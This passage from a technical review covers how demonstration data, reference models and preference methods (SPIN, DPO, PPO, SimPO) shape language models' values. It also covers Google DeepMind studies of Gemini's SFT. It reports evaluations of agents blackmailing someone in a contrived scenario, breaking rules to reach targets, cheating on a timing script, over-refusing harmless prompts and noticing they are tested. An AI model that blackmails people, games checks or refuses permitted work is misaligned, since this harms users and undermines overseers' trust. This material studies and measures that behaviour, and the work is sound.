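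3. Call the result π_{t+1} and let it write the negatives for the next iteration.

This is the DPO loss with λ in place of β, except that the reference model is updated at each iteration instead of staying frozen throughout training.

Suppose the only possible responses to a borderline request are to refuse or comply, and refusals make up 60 percent of the demonstrations and 20 percent of the current model's responses. In 48 percent of the pairs (0.6 × 0.8), the demonstration refuses and the model complies. In 8 percent (0.4 × 0.2), the demonstration complies and the model refuses. The other 44 percent contain the same response twice and don't affect training, because their loss is log 2 whatever the new model does. Among the pairs that differ, refusal is therefore the chosen response six times as often as compliance. The loss is lowest when λ times the rise in the log-odds of refusal equals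 log 6, or about 1.79. With λ = 2, the log-odds rise by 0.90 and the refusal rate goes from 20 to 38 percent. The rate rises only because refusal is more common in the demonstrations than in the model's responses.

The same reasoning with any number of responses gives the update that Chen and colleagues prove for this loss:

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · [p_data(y|x)/π_t(y|x)]^{1/λ}.

In the example, the odds of refusal rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × √6, or about 0.61. The proof assumes that the network can represent the new distribution and that training finds the minimum.

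### Why training stops at the demonstrations

Chen and colleagues also prove that training can come to rest only when the model matches the demonstrations. The argument has two halves.

If π_t equals p_data, then y and y′ come from the same distribution. A new model that favours some responses over others will therefore favour the generated response as often as the demonstration. Because the loss is convex, favouring the generated response raises it more than favouring the demonstration lowers it, so the new model cannot have a lower average loss than π_t.

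If π_t differs from p_data, the average of log[p_data/π_t] is higher on demonstrations than on π_t's own answers. The difference is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the two distributions, which is positive. So for a small enough λ, using p_data itself as the new model gives a loss below log 2, the loss at π_t. This means π_t does not minimize the loss, and training continues.

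Training does not always reach a resting point. Each iteration of the update multiplies the gap in log-odds between the model and the demonstrations by 1 − 1/λ. The table shows how the refusal rate in the example changes, with a target of 60 percent.

| λ | Start | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 38% | 49% | 55% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 90% | 20% | 90% |

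When λ is below 0.5, the swings grow. Real training does not fully minimise the loss at each iteration, so it may not swing like this, but Chen and colleagues note that raising λ near the end makes training more stable.

### What each input contributes

In the ideal case, SPIN and SFT have the same end point, which the demonstrations alone determine. Any value that SPIN adds to an SFT model must then have been in the demonstrations already, without the model having learned it from SFT. Chen and colleagues give an example consistent with this. Asked how commuters in Southampton travel, their starting model invented percentages for cars, bicycles and public transport. The demonstration began with a disclaimer about having no current data. After one iteration of SPIN, the model gave the same disclaimer and left out the percentages. OpenAI's models wrote these dialogues, so the habit of disclaiming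 knowledge probably came from OpenAI's own training.

The starting model and λ determine the path training takes, so they affect the result whenever a developer stops early. With λ = 2, a model that initially refused 90 percent of the time would refuse 79 percent of the time after one iteration and 65 percent after three. The model that started at 20 percent would be at 38 percent after one iteration and 55 percent after three. Chen and colleagues ran four iterations on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through SFT on the same dataset. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, with smaller gains each time. The shrinking gains suggest that training was approaching some limit, but they don't show that the limit was p_data.

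Training makes the model match the demonstrations only on the training prompts. Chen and colleagues used 50,000 prompts. If none of them concerned immigration, two models could both match the demonstrations perfectly and still give opposite answers to questions about it.

### Where practice departs from the theory

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran SPIN for five iterations in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*. The average score on ten tasks started at 38.56, peaked at 41.14 in the third iteration and fell to 40.62 by the fifth. They attribute the decline to the loss becoming constant once the model's answers equal the demonstrations, which makes any model optimal. *SPACE* (2025) gives the same explanation. It is correct for a pair of identical responses, but when only the distributions match, the convexity argument still makes the current model the only optimum. A likelier cause is noise, because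 with one sampled answer per prompt, the systematic difference between the demonstrations and the model's answers eventually becomes small compared with the random differences, and training fits the random ones.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to add a third response, written by the initial model, and train the current model's answers to be more probable than that response. They also drop the reference model from the loss. Average scores then rose throughout, to 43.47. However, training no longer settles once the model matches the demonstrations, because the extra term keeps pushing it away from the initial model's answers. The initial model therefore affects where training ends, which it did not do in SPIN.

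Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?* that the demonstrations became less probable during SPIN training than they had been at the start of the iteration. The loss still fell because the model's own earlier answers lost probability faster. Since probabilities add up to one, the missing probability must have gone to responses in neither set, and the data contain no information about what values those responses express. Xiao and colleagues avoided this by scoring each response separately instead of scoring the difference between the two responses in a pair. Their version solved 31.8 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 28.6 percent for SPIN.

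### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers from behaviour a reward that would make it optimal. In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) look for the reward whose best model, under the usual KL penalty, gives the demonstrations the highest probability. Training raises the reward on demonstrations and lowers it on the current model's answers. They show that SPIN is a special case in which the reward stays implicit and the model writes new answers only once per round. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the best version of their more general method averaged 61.03 on six benchmarks, barely above the 61.02 that SPIN reached after two rounds.

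When the size of the reward is limited, the reference model still affects where training ends. Li and colleagues consider a reference model that gives three responses with equal probability and demonstrations that contain only the third. SFT would raise the third response's probability to 100 percent. If the reward can range only from 0 to 2β, that probability reaches 79 percent and the other two responses keep about 11 percent each.

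In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) applied the idea to harmlessness. They took prompts from a public dataset of conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from an assistant, and had GPT-4 write the demonstrations. OpenAI's content filter blocked many of the requests, presumably those with the worst prompts, so 42,500 prompts yielded only 25,600 demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar fine-tuned GPT-2 on these demonstrations. They then trained a reward model to tell the fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's, sampled several answers to each new prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. They repeated the procedure for helpfulness with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

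GPT-4 compared the selected answers with ordinary answers from the SFT model and with answers selected by a reward model trained on human preferences.

| Task | Compared with | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | SFT model | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| Harmlessness | Preference-trained selection | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Helpfulness | SFT model | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Helpfulness | Preference-trained selection | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

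Demonstrations were therefore about as good a source of reward as labelled comparisons on these two tasks, and somewhat better for harmlessness.

### Rewarding the distance from the base model

A perfect version of Sun and van der Schaar's reward model would compute the logarithm of the ratio between the fine-tuned and the original model's probabilities. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, skip the reward model and calculate this ratio directly:

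r(x,y) = log[π_SFT(y|x)/π_base(y|x)].

Training starts with SFT on the base model, then continues with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using r as the reward. Because r can score any answer to any prompt, the PPO stage can use prompts that have no demonstrations, which SPIN cannot do.

In the main experiment, the demonstrations came from a mixture of 326,000 instruction examples, and the PPO prompts came from a different dataset. Mistral-7B's average score on four benchmarks rose from 29.96 after SFT to 32.43 after PPO. SPIN, starting from the same SFT model, lowered the score to 28.29. With Llama-3-8B, accuracy at following precise instructions rose from 28.4 to 41.5 percent, while PPO with a reward model trained on preferences reached 31.1 percent.

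This reward has a different end point from SPIN. Suppose the base model refuses a borderline request 20 percent of the time, and SFT has raised this to the demonstrations' 60 percent. If the KL penalty is measured from the SFT model, the general solution is

π∗ ∝ π_SFT · (π_SFT/π_base)^{1/c},

where c is the KL coefficient. Zhang and colleagues set c to 0.2 or 0.5. Even at 0.5, the odds of refusal would go from 1.5 to 54, a refusal rate of 98 percent. The method does not copy the demonstrations but continues in the direction from the base model to the SFT model, and so exaggerates whatever SFT changed. Zhang and colleagues used very small learning rates and two passes over the prompts, so their models probably moved only a little way along this path.

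### What the papers measured

None of these papers measured the trained models' expressed values, for example through questions about contested topics or rankings of competing values. Most of their results are scores for mathematics, knowledge, common sense and following instructions.

Some results come close. Chen and colleagues report a gain of more than 5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Xiao and colleagues trained on the responses that people had chosen in a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and GPT-4 preferred their model's answers to the chosen ones about 60 percent of the time. That experiment still relied on human judgment, because people had picked the demonstrations by comparing them with alternatives. Its win rate also doesn't separate harmlessness from general quality. Sun and van der Schaar's harmlessness task has the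 same measurement problem, but no one compared responses to produce its training signal.

The most informative results come from testing a reward model rather than a language model's answers. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to score dialogues from UltraChat, the collection SPIN also used, above the current language model's answers. They tested it on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The benchmark measures how often the reward model scores the better response higher, which guessing would do 50 percent of the time.

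| Reward model | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.3% | 50.1% | 62.2% | 74.1% |
| After one iteration | 83.4% | 58.6% | 50.2% | 81.7% |
| After two iterations | 79.6% | 62.7% | 48.9% | 87.9% |

The reward became much better at identifying good conversation but lost whatever ability it had to judge safety. One explanation is that ordinary dialogues rarely call for a refusal, so refusals did not help distinguish the demonstrations from the model's answers. Zeng and colleagues did not test whether the model trained on this reward also became less safe.

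### Style, authorship and values

The safety scores illustrate a general worry about these methods. A learner that earns reward for distinguishing demonstrations from its own outputs can use any difference between them, such as length, formatting or verb choice. It might learn to write like the demonstrator without learning any of the demonstrator's values. Sun and van der Schaar raise this problem themselves and call it heterogeneity.

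The problem would disappear if SPIN reached its exact equilibrium, where the model matches the whole distribution of demonstrations, including their values as well as their style. But real training stops earlier, and the model tends to learn style first because style shows in every response, while a refusal policy shows only in responses to requests that might warrant refusal. A fixed reward makes this worse because it can keep rewarding a stylistic feature even after the model uses it more than the demonstrations do.

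Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) observed this in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. Their reward could use only eight features of a response, including its length, its topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Another model supplied these last two scores, so the training still involved a judge, but it can still show which differences a reward of this kind picks up. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, which averaged 532 tokens. When the researchers fitted the reward once and froze it, it gave longer responses higher scores, and the model's answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. By the end, the reward scored a randomly chosen demonstration above a randomly chosen model answer only 7.6 percent of the time.

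Refitting the reward during training, as SPIN does implicitly, kept the answers near 648 tokens. A judge model preferred the trained model to the original in 85.8 percent of decided comparisons, against 58.1 percent with the frozen reward. When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features, the frozen reward did almost as well as the refitted one (83.7 percent against 84.6).

Self-Rewarding PPO also uses a frozen reward, and its results show signs of the same problem. Zhang and colleagues tested it on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers with those of a baseline, and reported win rates with and without a correction for the judge's preference for longer answers. In one setup, with 9,000 GPT-4 responses added to the demonstrations, PPO raised the uncorrected win rate from 16.2 to 21.2 percent for Mistral and from 14.3 to 23.5 percent for Llama. The corrected rates fell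 slightly, from 22.6 to 21.7 percent for Mistral and from 19.7 to 19.2 percent for Llama, so most of the uncorrected gain apparently came from longer answers. In the main experiment, though, Mistral's corrected rate also rose, from 9.0 to 12.5 percent, so length doesn't explain all of PPO's gains.

Sun and van der Schaar's solution was to keep the demonstrations out of the reward model's training data. They trained it on answers from the same network before and after SFT, so it could not rely on quirks of GPT-4 that GPT-2 was unable to copy. It selected better answers than reward models trained directly on the demonstrations. However, it could still use every stylistic habit that SFT had taught. GPT-4 also both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results in the table, so if it rates its own style more highly, some of the apparent gain in harmlessness comes from the answers resembling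 GPT-4's. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because separate reward models trained on preferences also gave the method higher scores.

Separating the effects of values and style would require demonstrations that differ in values but not in style. The survey answers that Liu and colleagues matched to Democratic or Republican majorities come close, because both sets use the same answer options. If self-play on each set produced models that took different political sides, style could not explain the difference.

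## Two sets of demonstrations and the pull of the reference model

*Value Drifts*, by Bhatia and colleagues, tests which side models take on contested questions, which the developers of the self-play methods did not do for their own models. In a swap experiment, Bhatia and colleagues first trained the same base models on two different sets of demonstrations and measured their stances on the 550 questions at each saved checkpoint. They then trained the resulting models on preference pairs, which shows how firmly the demonstrations had fixed those stances.

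### One swap, four base models

The base models were Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. One set of demonstrations, WildChat, consists of real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers used about 256,000 English examples from it. The other set, Alpaca, has about 47,000 examples. Its creators started from 175 tasks written by people and had an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, produce more tasks and answer them. Neither dataset was meant to teach values. WildChat records whatever users asked, and Alpaca teaches a model to follow instructions.

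Bhatia and colleagues describe each change with two numbers. The drift magnitude for a stance s on a topic T is the model's average probability of taking that stance at the end of a training stage, minus the same probability at the start:

M = v_end(T)_s − v_start(T)_s.

A magnitude of 0.38 is a rise of 38 percentage points. The drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before the stance comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest value.

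On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 points. Training on Alpaca left that share almost unchanged and raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points. Both changes had a drift time of 0.09, which is roughly when the researchers saved the first checkpoint, so the stances may have moved even sooner. SFT also sets the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini models.

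| Base model | Neutral after WildChat | Neutral after Alpaca | Supportive after WildChat | Supportive after Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3B | +38 | +1 | −12 | +15 |
| Llama 3, 8B | +36 | +1 | −12 | +13 |
| Qwen 3, 4B | +36 | +5 | −22 | +1 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | +31 | −7 | −20 | +7 |

Alpaca's effect looks unreliable when measured against the base model, since it made the smaller Llama model clearly more supportive and the smaller Qwen model hardly more so. The difference between the two datasets is much more consistent across models. Both versions of a model start from the same weights, so subtracting one drift from the other gives the gap between the finished models. In the order of the table, the four models were 27, 25, 23 and 27 points more supportive after Alpaca than after WildChat, and 37, 35, 31 and 38 points less neutral.

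The theory of SFT predicts this steadiness if the demonstrations determine the end point and the base model determines only the starting point. The steadiness doesn't prove this, because the subtraction would cancel out any influence of the base model that was equally strong under both datasets. Alpaca's smaller effect is also unlikely to come from its shorter training run. It has fewer than a fifth as many examples, but most of the stances it changed had settled within the first fifth of training.

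One published example shows what kind of answer can be labeled neutral. Asked if schools may teach children about different gender identities, the 8-billion-parameter Llama base model answered yes, and so did the version trained on Alpaca. The version trained on WildChat first disclaimed any personal opinions, then said that schools have a responsibility to provide an inclusive environment, which includes teaching about gender identities. A reader might well call that a supportive answer with a disclaimer in front. Some of the neutrality that the model picked up from WildChat may therefore be a stylistic habit, learned as easily as any other.

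The scoring seems fairly robust. When Bhatia and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro score 25,000 of the same answers, it chose the same label as GPT-4o 93 percent of the time. However, the labels capture only stances, and the same stance can rest on different values. The researchers acknowledge that opposition to immigration counts the same whether the grounds are economic or cultural.

### What was in the demonstrations

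To compare the models with their training data, Bhatia and colleagues estimated the stances in each dataset. They embedded the 550 questions and all the training examples, and kept every example with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to some question. GPT-4o then classified these by stance. Depending on the version of the paper, WildChat is 62.8 or 72.3 percent neutral, and Alpaca is 61.9 or 67 percent supportive. In either version, each dataset's most common stance matches the direction in which it moved the smaller Llama model on immigration.

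Bhatia and colleagues attribute WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5, which was known for refusing requests and avoiding opinions. If they are right, the trained models learned a habit that OpenAI had trained into GPT-3.5, and human judgments from OpenAI's training reached these models through demonstrations that nobody had ranked. But switching datasets changed both the prompts and the teacher. WildChat's users asked for opinions and argued about politics, while Alpaca consists mostly of tasks. The neutral answers may have required both GPT-3.5's caution and prompts that elicited it, as in the complementary pattern described earlier.

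The match between datasets and models is also weaker evidence than it looks. The similarity threshold selects examples that share a subject with the test questions, but the researchers did not retrain the models without them. Rosser and Lee found that coding problems alone could give an Olmo model a liberal lean, so examples outside the retrieved sample might have produced some of the stances here. GPT-4o also judged each conversation as a whole, so a user's opinion could count towards a dataset's profile even when its responses were noncommittal.

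Training on Alpaca also didn't make the models support whatever the question was about. On the death penalty, the share of supportive answers fell by 3 to 8 points in all four models, so you can't infer much about any one topic from a percentage pooled over all eleven.

### Why ordinary preference pairs moved stances less

In the second stage, Bhatia and colleagues trained the SFT models on preference pairs, with chosen and rejected labels, from two popular datasets. The UltraFeedback labels come from ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and the HH-RLHF labels come from comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. This stage therefore relies on judgments of outputs, but it can still show what happens to values from the demonstrations when later training rewards something else.

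They compared PPO, using a reward model fitted to the pairs, with DPO and with simple preference optimization (SimPO). PPO and DPO both take the finished SFT model as the reference, while SimPO has no reference model. SimPO's loss is

−log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻|x) − γ ),

where |y| is the length of a response in tokens and γ a margin by which the chosen response should win. Dividing by the length keeps long responses from scoring badly merely because they contain more tokens.

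Bhatia and colleagues conclude that these datasets cause minimal or no drift. But the smaller Llama model's neutral answers changed after SFT on WildChat and a second stage on UltraFeedback, so their conclusion may not hold in every case.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −5 | −13 | −10 |
| Immigration | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| Climate change | −18 | −10 | −24 |

Neutrality fell in all nine cases. On climate change, SFT on WildChat had raised it by 25 points, and SimPO then lowered it by 24. On immigration, SimPO raised supportive answers by 18 points, slightly more than the 15 points counted as Alpaca's distinctive effect. Preference training on ordinary data still changed the stances, though less than SFT on WildChat did.

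Other studies attribute the influence differently. *Where do LLM values come from* reports that Olmo 3's values changed most during both SFT and DPO. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* also reports large shifts early in training, but the base model and its pretraining data had more persistent effects than the feedback dataset or the alignment method. These studies measured values in other ways, so the results may not conflict.

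Bhatia and colleagues explain the small drifts by the value gap, their term for the difference in stance between the chosen and rejected responses. They measure it as the Euclidean distance between the two responses' probabilities of being supportive, neutral and opposed. If the chosen response scores (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the rejected one (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the distance is about 0.14. A pair scoring (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0.9) has a distance of about 1.27, close to the maximum of 1.41. In both popular datasets, most pairs had distances near zero, and the two responses often differed only in style or tone.

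This fits the general solution, in which a reward that is equal for two stances leaves their odds unchanged. But a large value gap doesn't guarantee a change in stance, because the gap doesn't show which stance a pair favours. If half of the pairs favoured supporting immigration and half favoured opposing it, every pair could have a large gap and the average push would still be zero. Liu and colleagues' experiment used a similarly balanced mixture of party opinions, and DPO left the models near their starting points. A small gap doesn't guarantee stability either, because a model can change its stance as a side effect of learning a style. For example, rewarding direct answers over hedged ones would lower neutrality without favouring either side. The uniform fall in neutral answers on UltraFeedback looks like such an effect, though Bhatia and colleagues did not test for it.

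### The same pairs with the labels reversed

To test whether the methods could change values at all, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a large value gap between paired responses. They took 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF that related to the eleven topics. For each prompt, they instructed Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to write one response supporting a given position and another opposing it. For example, one user asked how widely people share the view that the United States should restrict immigration. The response supporting immigration stressed how many people and experts favour openness, while the opposing response confirmed that the view is common and explained the reasons for it.

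The researchers then trained on the pairs with the supportive response always chosen (the support-aligned runs) and with every label reversed (the oppose-aligned runs). The text was identical in both, so any difference in the results comes from the labels. (Researchers have also flipped preference pairs in the Olmo 3 data.) The labels came from a fixed rule, and nobody compared the responses in a pair. The DPO and SimPO runs therefore resemble training on size-ordered pairs, except that the rule here explicitly favours a particular value.

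The next table gives the change in the stance that the labels favoured, averaged over the eleven topics. All the models had gone through SFT on WildChat.

| Method | Llama 3B, support chosen | Llama 3B, opposition chosen | Qwen 4B, support chosen | Qwen 4B, opposition chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | +5 | −2 | +1 |
| DPO | +42 | +49 | +44 | +23 |
| SimPO | +17 | +1 | +15 | 0 |

DPO could override what a model had learned from the demonstrations. On abortion, it raised the Llama model's support by 84 points in one run and its opposition by 90 in the other. PPO hardly moved the models, and SimPO moved them only towards support.

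In the oppose-aligned DPO run on immigration, opposition rose by 46 points, neutral answers fell by 40 and support fell by 6, according to the paper's appendix table. The main text mistakenly gives the change in *support* as 0.46, which would mean that training against immigration increased the model's support for it.

Bhatia and colleagues infer that DPO strongly amplifies a stance the SFT model already favours but shifts the model only partway towards one it rarely takes. Qwen's results are consistent with this, since the stance each run favoured rose more in the support-aligned run on nine of the eleven topics. But for Llama, it rose more in the oppose-aligned run on six. On five topics, including abortion and the death penalty, Llama's opposition rose by more than 50 points in the oppose-aligned run, so opposition must have become the model's most common stance.

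The general solution can explain both patterns. Training on a given reward multiplies the odds of a stance. Doubling the odds raises a stance from 30 to 46 percent if it is already common, but only from 2 to 4 percent if it is rare. A modest increase in the odds therefore mainly affects stances that are already common, which may be why SimPO appeared to work in only one direction. A very large increase reverses the pattern, because a stance that starts at 2 percent has more room to rise than one that starts at 30.

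The results for racism and family values in these averages are hard to interpret. When the labels favoured opposing racism, the Llama model's measured *support* for racism rose by 18 points, and when they favoured supporting it, measured support fell by 7. GPT-4o was given only the word "racism" as the topic and may have counted answers in favour of racial equality as supportive. For family values, the two sides were diverse and traditional families, and measured support rose by about 20 points in both runs. Someone who defends traditional families also supports "family and relationship values", so the label doesn't distinguish the two sides.

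### How much the reference model holds back

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the contrast between PPO and DPO to PPO's KL penalty, which ties the model to its reference, but the penalty cannot be the whole explanation. DPO also ties the model to its reference, through the constant β. Bhatia and colleagues set the penalty at 0.05 for PPO and β at 0.1 for DPO. The general solution shifts the log-odds by the difference in reward divided by β, so the same reward should have moved the PPO model twice as far as the DPO model, but the PPO model moved much less.

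The learning rates differed far more. Bhatia and colleagues used 0.00001 for DPO, 20 times the rate for PPO and SimPO. SimPO also moved the models less than DPO did, although its loss has no reference model. If the reference model were the main restraint, SimPO should have moved them the most. The researchers suggested that SimPO's margin γ kept its changes small, but varying γ made little difference in their tests. The lower learning rate is a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap. All three settings followed earlier recommendations, so the comparison is a fair guide to what a developer would get by default, but it does not show how the methods would differ at equal learning rates.

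Results from the models trained on Alpaca also count against the idea that PPO always preserves values. In the oppose-aligned run, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 37 points. However, the tables list identical drift magnitudes for Llama and Qwen on every topic and with every method, so someone almost certainly copied one model's results into the other's table. It is unclear which model the numbers came from.

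Varying β alone is a better test, because the pairs, the starting model and the learning rate stay the same. Bhatia and colleagues did this with the smaller Llama model after SFT on WildChat. With PPO, a large penalty kept the model near its reference and a smaller one allowed more drift, as the general solution predicts.

For DPO, they describe the opposite, writing that a smaller β gives less drift because the model "adheres more closely to the reference policy". But in the standard formula, a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference model. The appendix plots the share of supportive answers on abortion, immigration and climate change at different values of β but gives no numbers, so the paper reports no measured effect to compare with the formula.

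The mathematics does allow a smaller β to reduce drift under some conditions. Let m be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, relative to the reference model. The DPO loss for a pair is then −log σ(βm), and the strength with which it pushes m upward is

β · σ(−βm).

When training starts, m is zero and the push is β/2. Under plain gradient descent, halving β would halve the first steps, and a short run might end with less drift. But Bhatia and colleagues trained with Adam, at least for SFT and PPO, and Adam rescales its steps so that a constant factor such as β largely cancels. β still determines how large m must grow before the push fades. The factor σ(−βm) falls from 0.5 to about 0.02 when βm reaches 4, which happens at m = 40 if β is 0.1 but at m = 8 if β is 0.5. The smaller β should therefore let the model move further from its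 reference, which agrees with the usual account.

The general solution assumes a finite difference in reward, but the labels on the synthetic pairs always favour the same side, so the loss keeps falling as m grows, whatever β is. The reference model therefore cannot fix an end point for these pairs, and β only affects how far the model has moved by the time training stops. With mixed labels, there is an end point. If labellers chose the supportive answer 73 percent of the time, the difference in reward would be about 1, and the log-odds would settle 10 above the reference model's with a β of 0.1 and 2 above with a β of 0.5. Wu, Xie and colleagues also found in *β-DPO* that DPO's performance is sensitive to both β and the quality of the preference data.

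Even a clean β experiment would test only part of the reference model's influence. In all these runs, training also starts from the reference model, and changing β doesn't change the starting weights. Separating the two roles would require a run that starts from the WildChat model but measures departure from the Alpaca model. If the finished model gave fewer neutral answers than one that started from the WildChat model and was also tied to it, the difference would come from the reference model alone.

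## Swapping the teacher or the prompts in supervised fine-tuning

Replacing WildChat with Alpaca changed both the prompts and the teacher, so Bhatia and colleagues could not tell which change had made their models neutral. In 2026, Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability team published two informal reports that help separate the two effects. One measures how much of the Gemini models' safety behaviour is already present after SFT. For the other, the team swapped teachers and prompts to find which part of the SFT data produces particular traits.

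### Gemini models that stop after SFT

For Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, the team took the pretraining-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, trained them on Gemini's SFT data and stopped there. They compared these models with the production versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning, on five kinds of test:

- ODCV, a public benchmark of whether an agent breaks rules to reach a target.
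- Single-prompt dilemmas adapted from Petri, an automated auditing tool. A judge model recorded how often the model made the wrong decision and how often it showed awareness of being tested.
- Refusal tests, which count refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful and unsafe answers to harmful prompts.
- A programming task in which the model had to speed up an algorithm, with a timing script that it could not edit. A judge model counted the attempts that cheated.
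- 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio, where judge models looked for a list of behaviours in the responses.

The SFT-only models and the production models scored similarly throughout, which the team had not expected. They warn that this may not hold for other model families or later Gemini versions, and that many of the behaviours flagged in the user prompts were probably false alarms.

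The later stages add little to these scores in this comparison, but they might still have an effect on their own. If SFT and reinforcement learning can each teach a model to refuse, leaving out reinforcement learning changes nothing, as in the redundant pattern described earlier. One reader of the report suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may be weak. Another asked how much of the behaviour came from pretraining alone, but the comparison can't show this because every model in it had SFT.

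Gemini is also not an example of training without judgments, because a model trained with reinforcement learning may have written the SFT responses. The team concludes that a behaviour is easier to transfer to later models once a teacher has it, for example from reinforcement learning.

### Comparing two training pipelines piece by piece

If SFT produces an unwanted behaviour, the obvious remedy is to delete the responses that show it. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Google DeepMind reports that this often works surprisingly badly, as Rosser and Lee also found with Olmo. To learn why, the team developed "post-training diffing", which exchanges the parts of two training pipelines. The original pipeline must produce a model with the trait, and the alternative pipeline a model without it. Here Gemini 3 Flash was the original and Olmo 3 the alternative. The method has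 three steps:

1. Train the original base model on the alternative prompts and responses. If the trait remains, either pretraining has fixed it, or the prompts leave the behaviour open and the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining.
2. Train the same base model on the same prompts, but with responses from the original model's family. If the trait appears, the alternative prompts are enough to produce it, so a difference in prompts does not explain why only one pipeline has the trait.
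3. If the trait appears in step 2 but not in step 1, the responses carry it. Mix the two sets of responses on the same prompts to find out which ones matter. (The report states this condition the wrong way round, but the sentences that follow make the meaning clear.)

The team applied the method to three traits of the SFT-only Gemini model: date confusion, blackmail and negative emotion. To measure date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is really 2026, they gave it 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026. For blackmail, they used a highly contrived scenario in which the model works as an agent and has an opportunity to blackmail someone. For negative emotion, they repeatedly told the model that it was wrong, and a judge model rated the intensity of the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.

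The training data was 10,000 prompts drawn at random from Olmo's SFT data, with four alternative sets of responses. One set was the original responses from Olmo's data, written by the Chinese models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three.

Date confusion and blackmail depended on which model wrote the training responses. Both persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the teacher and disappeared when Olmo answered the same prompts. Runs with Kimi and GLM as teachers fit this pattern, so it does not depend on an oddity of Olmo's data. A student's score generally moved in the direction of its teacher's, but students showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers.

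The finished Olmo model's low blackmail score may reflect limited ability, because the model almost never noticed that it could blackmail anyone. But the Gemini model trained on Olmo's responses noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other Gemini models, and it was the least likely to blackmail someone when it did notice. The choice of teacher therefore affected how the model acted on the opportunity, as well as how often it noticed it.

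Negative emotion fell when the team replaced Gemini's SFT data with the Olmo prompts, and the choice of teacher then made little difference. The team concludes that the trait depends on the prompt distribution. This is the most natural reading, although the replacement also changed the amount of data and may have changed the teacher, since the responses in Gemini's SFT data may differ from those of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team is also unsure which feature of Gemini's prompts matters. The prompts may leave the model's reaction to criticism open, or they may provoke frustrated responses that the student then imitates, in which case the trait would need both the prompts and the teacher. The base model also contributed, since Gemini's base model expressed more negative emotion than Olmo's after training on the same Olmo data.

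### Why replacing responses works when deleting them does not

The team next mixed Gemini's and Olmo's responses at random. Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses. The blackmail rate was noisier, and it seemed to take fewer Gemini responses to raise it.

They then used a judge model to select prompts for which either Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date (734 of the 10,000) or involved role-play (540). For each selection, the team trained one model with the selected responses replaced and another with the selected prompts deleted. They did this once starting from Gemini's responses and once starting from Olmo's. The table shows the results for date confusion with the date prompts and for blackmail with the role-play prompts.

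| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's responses | Olmo's responses | Trait appears |
| Deleted | Olmo's responses | Almost no change from Olmo's responses throughout |
| Olmo's responses | Gemini's responses | Trait disappears |
| Deleted | Gemini's responses | Almost no change from Gemini's responses throughout |

Changing the teacher on 5 to 7 percent of the prompts was enough to add or remove a trait, while deleting the same prompts had almost no effect.

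An example with invented numbers shows how both results can be true. Suppose the responses to the date prompts change the log-odds of date confusion by +4 if Gemini wrote them and by −4 if Olmo did, and the responses to all the other prompts change it by +2 or −2 in the same way. With Gemini's responses throughout, the log-odds are 6, a rate of 99.8 percent. Deleting the date prompts leaves log-odds of 2, or 88 percent. Replacing Gemini's responses to them with Olmo's gives −2, or 12 percent. Replacement lowers the rate further because it adds evidence against date confusion as well as removing the evidence for it. The real model is not this simple, since date confusion rose more evenly under random mixing than it would in the example.

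Google DeepMind calls the selected prompts "sufficient and necessary" for the traits. Gemini's responses to those prompts are not necessary, however, because the traits remain without those responses. Training on responses that demonstrate the opposite behavior, on prompts where a trait would show, removes it. A developer who finds an unwanted trait should therefore try rewriting the responses before trying deletion.

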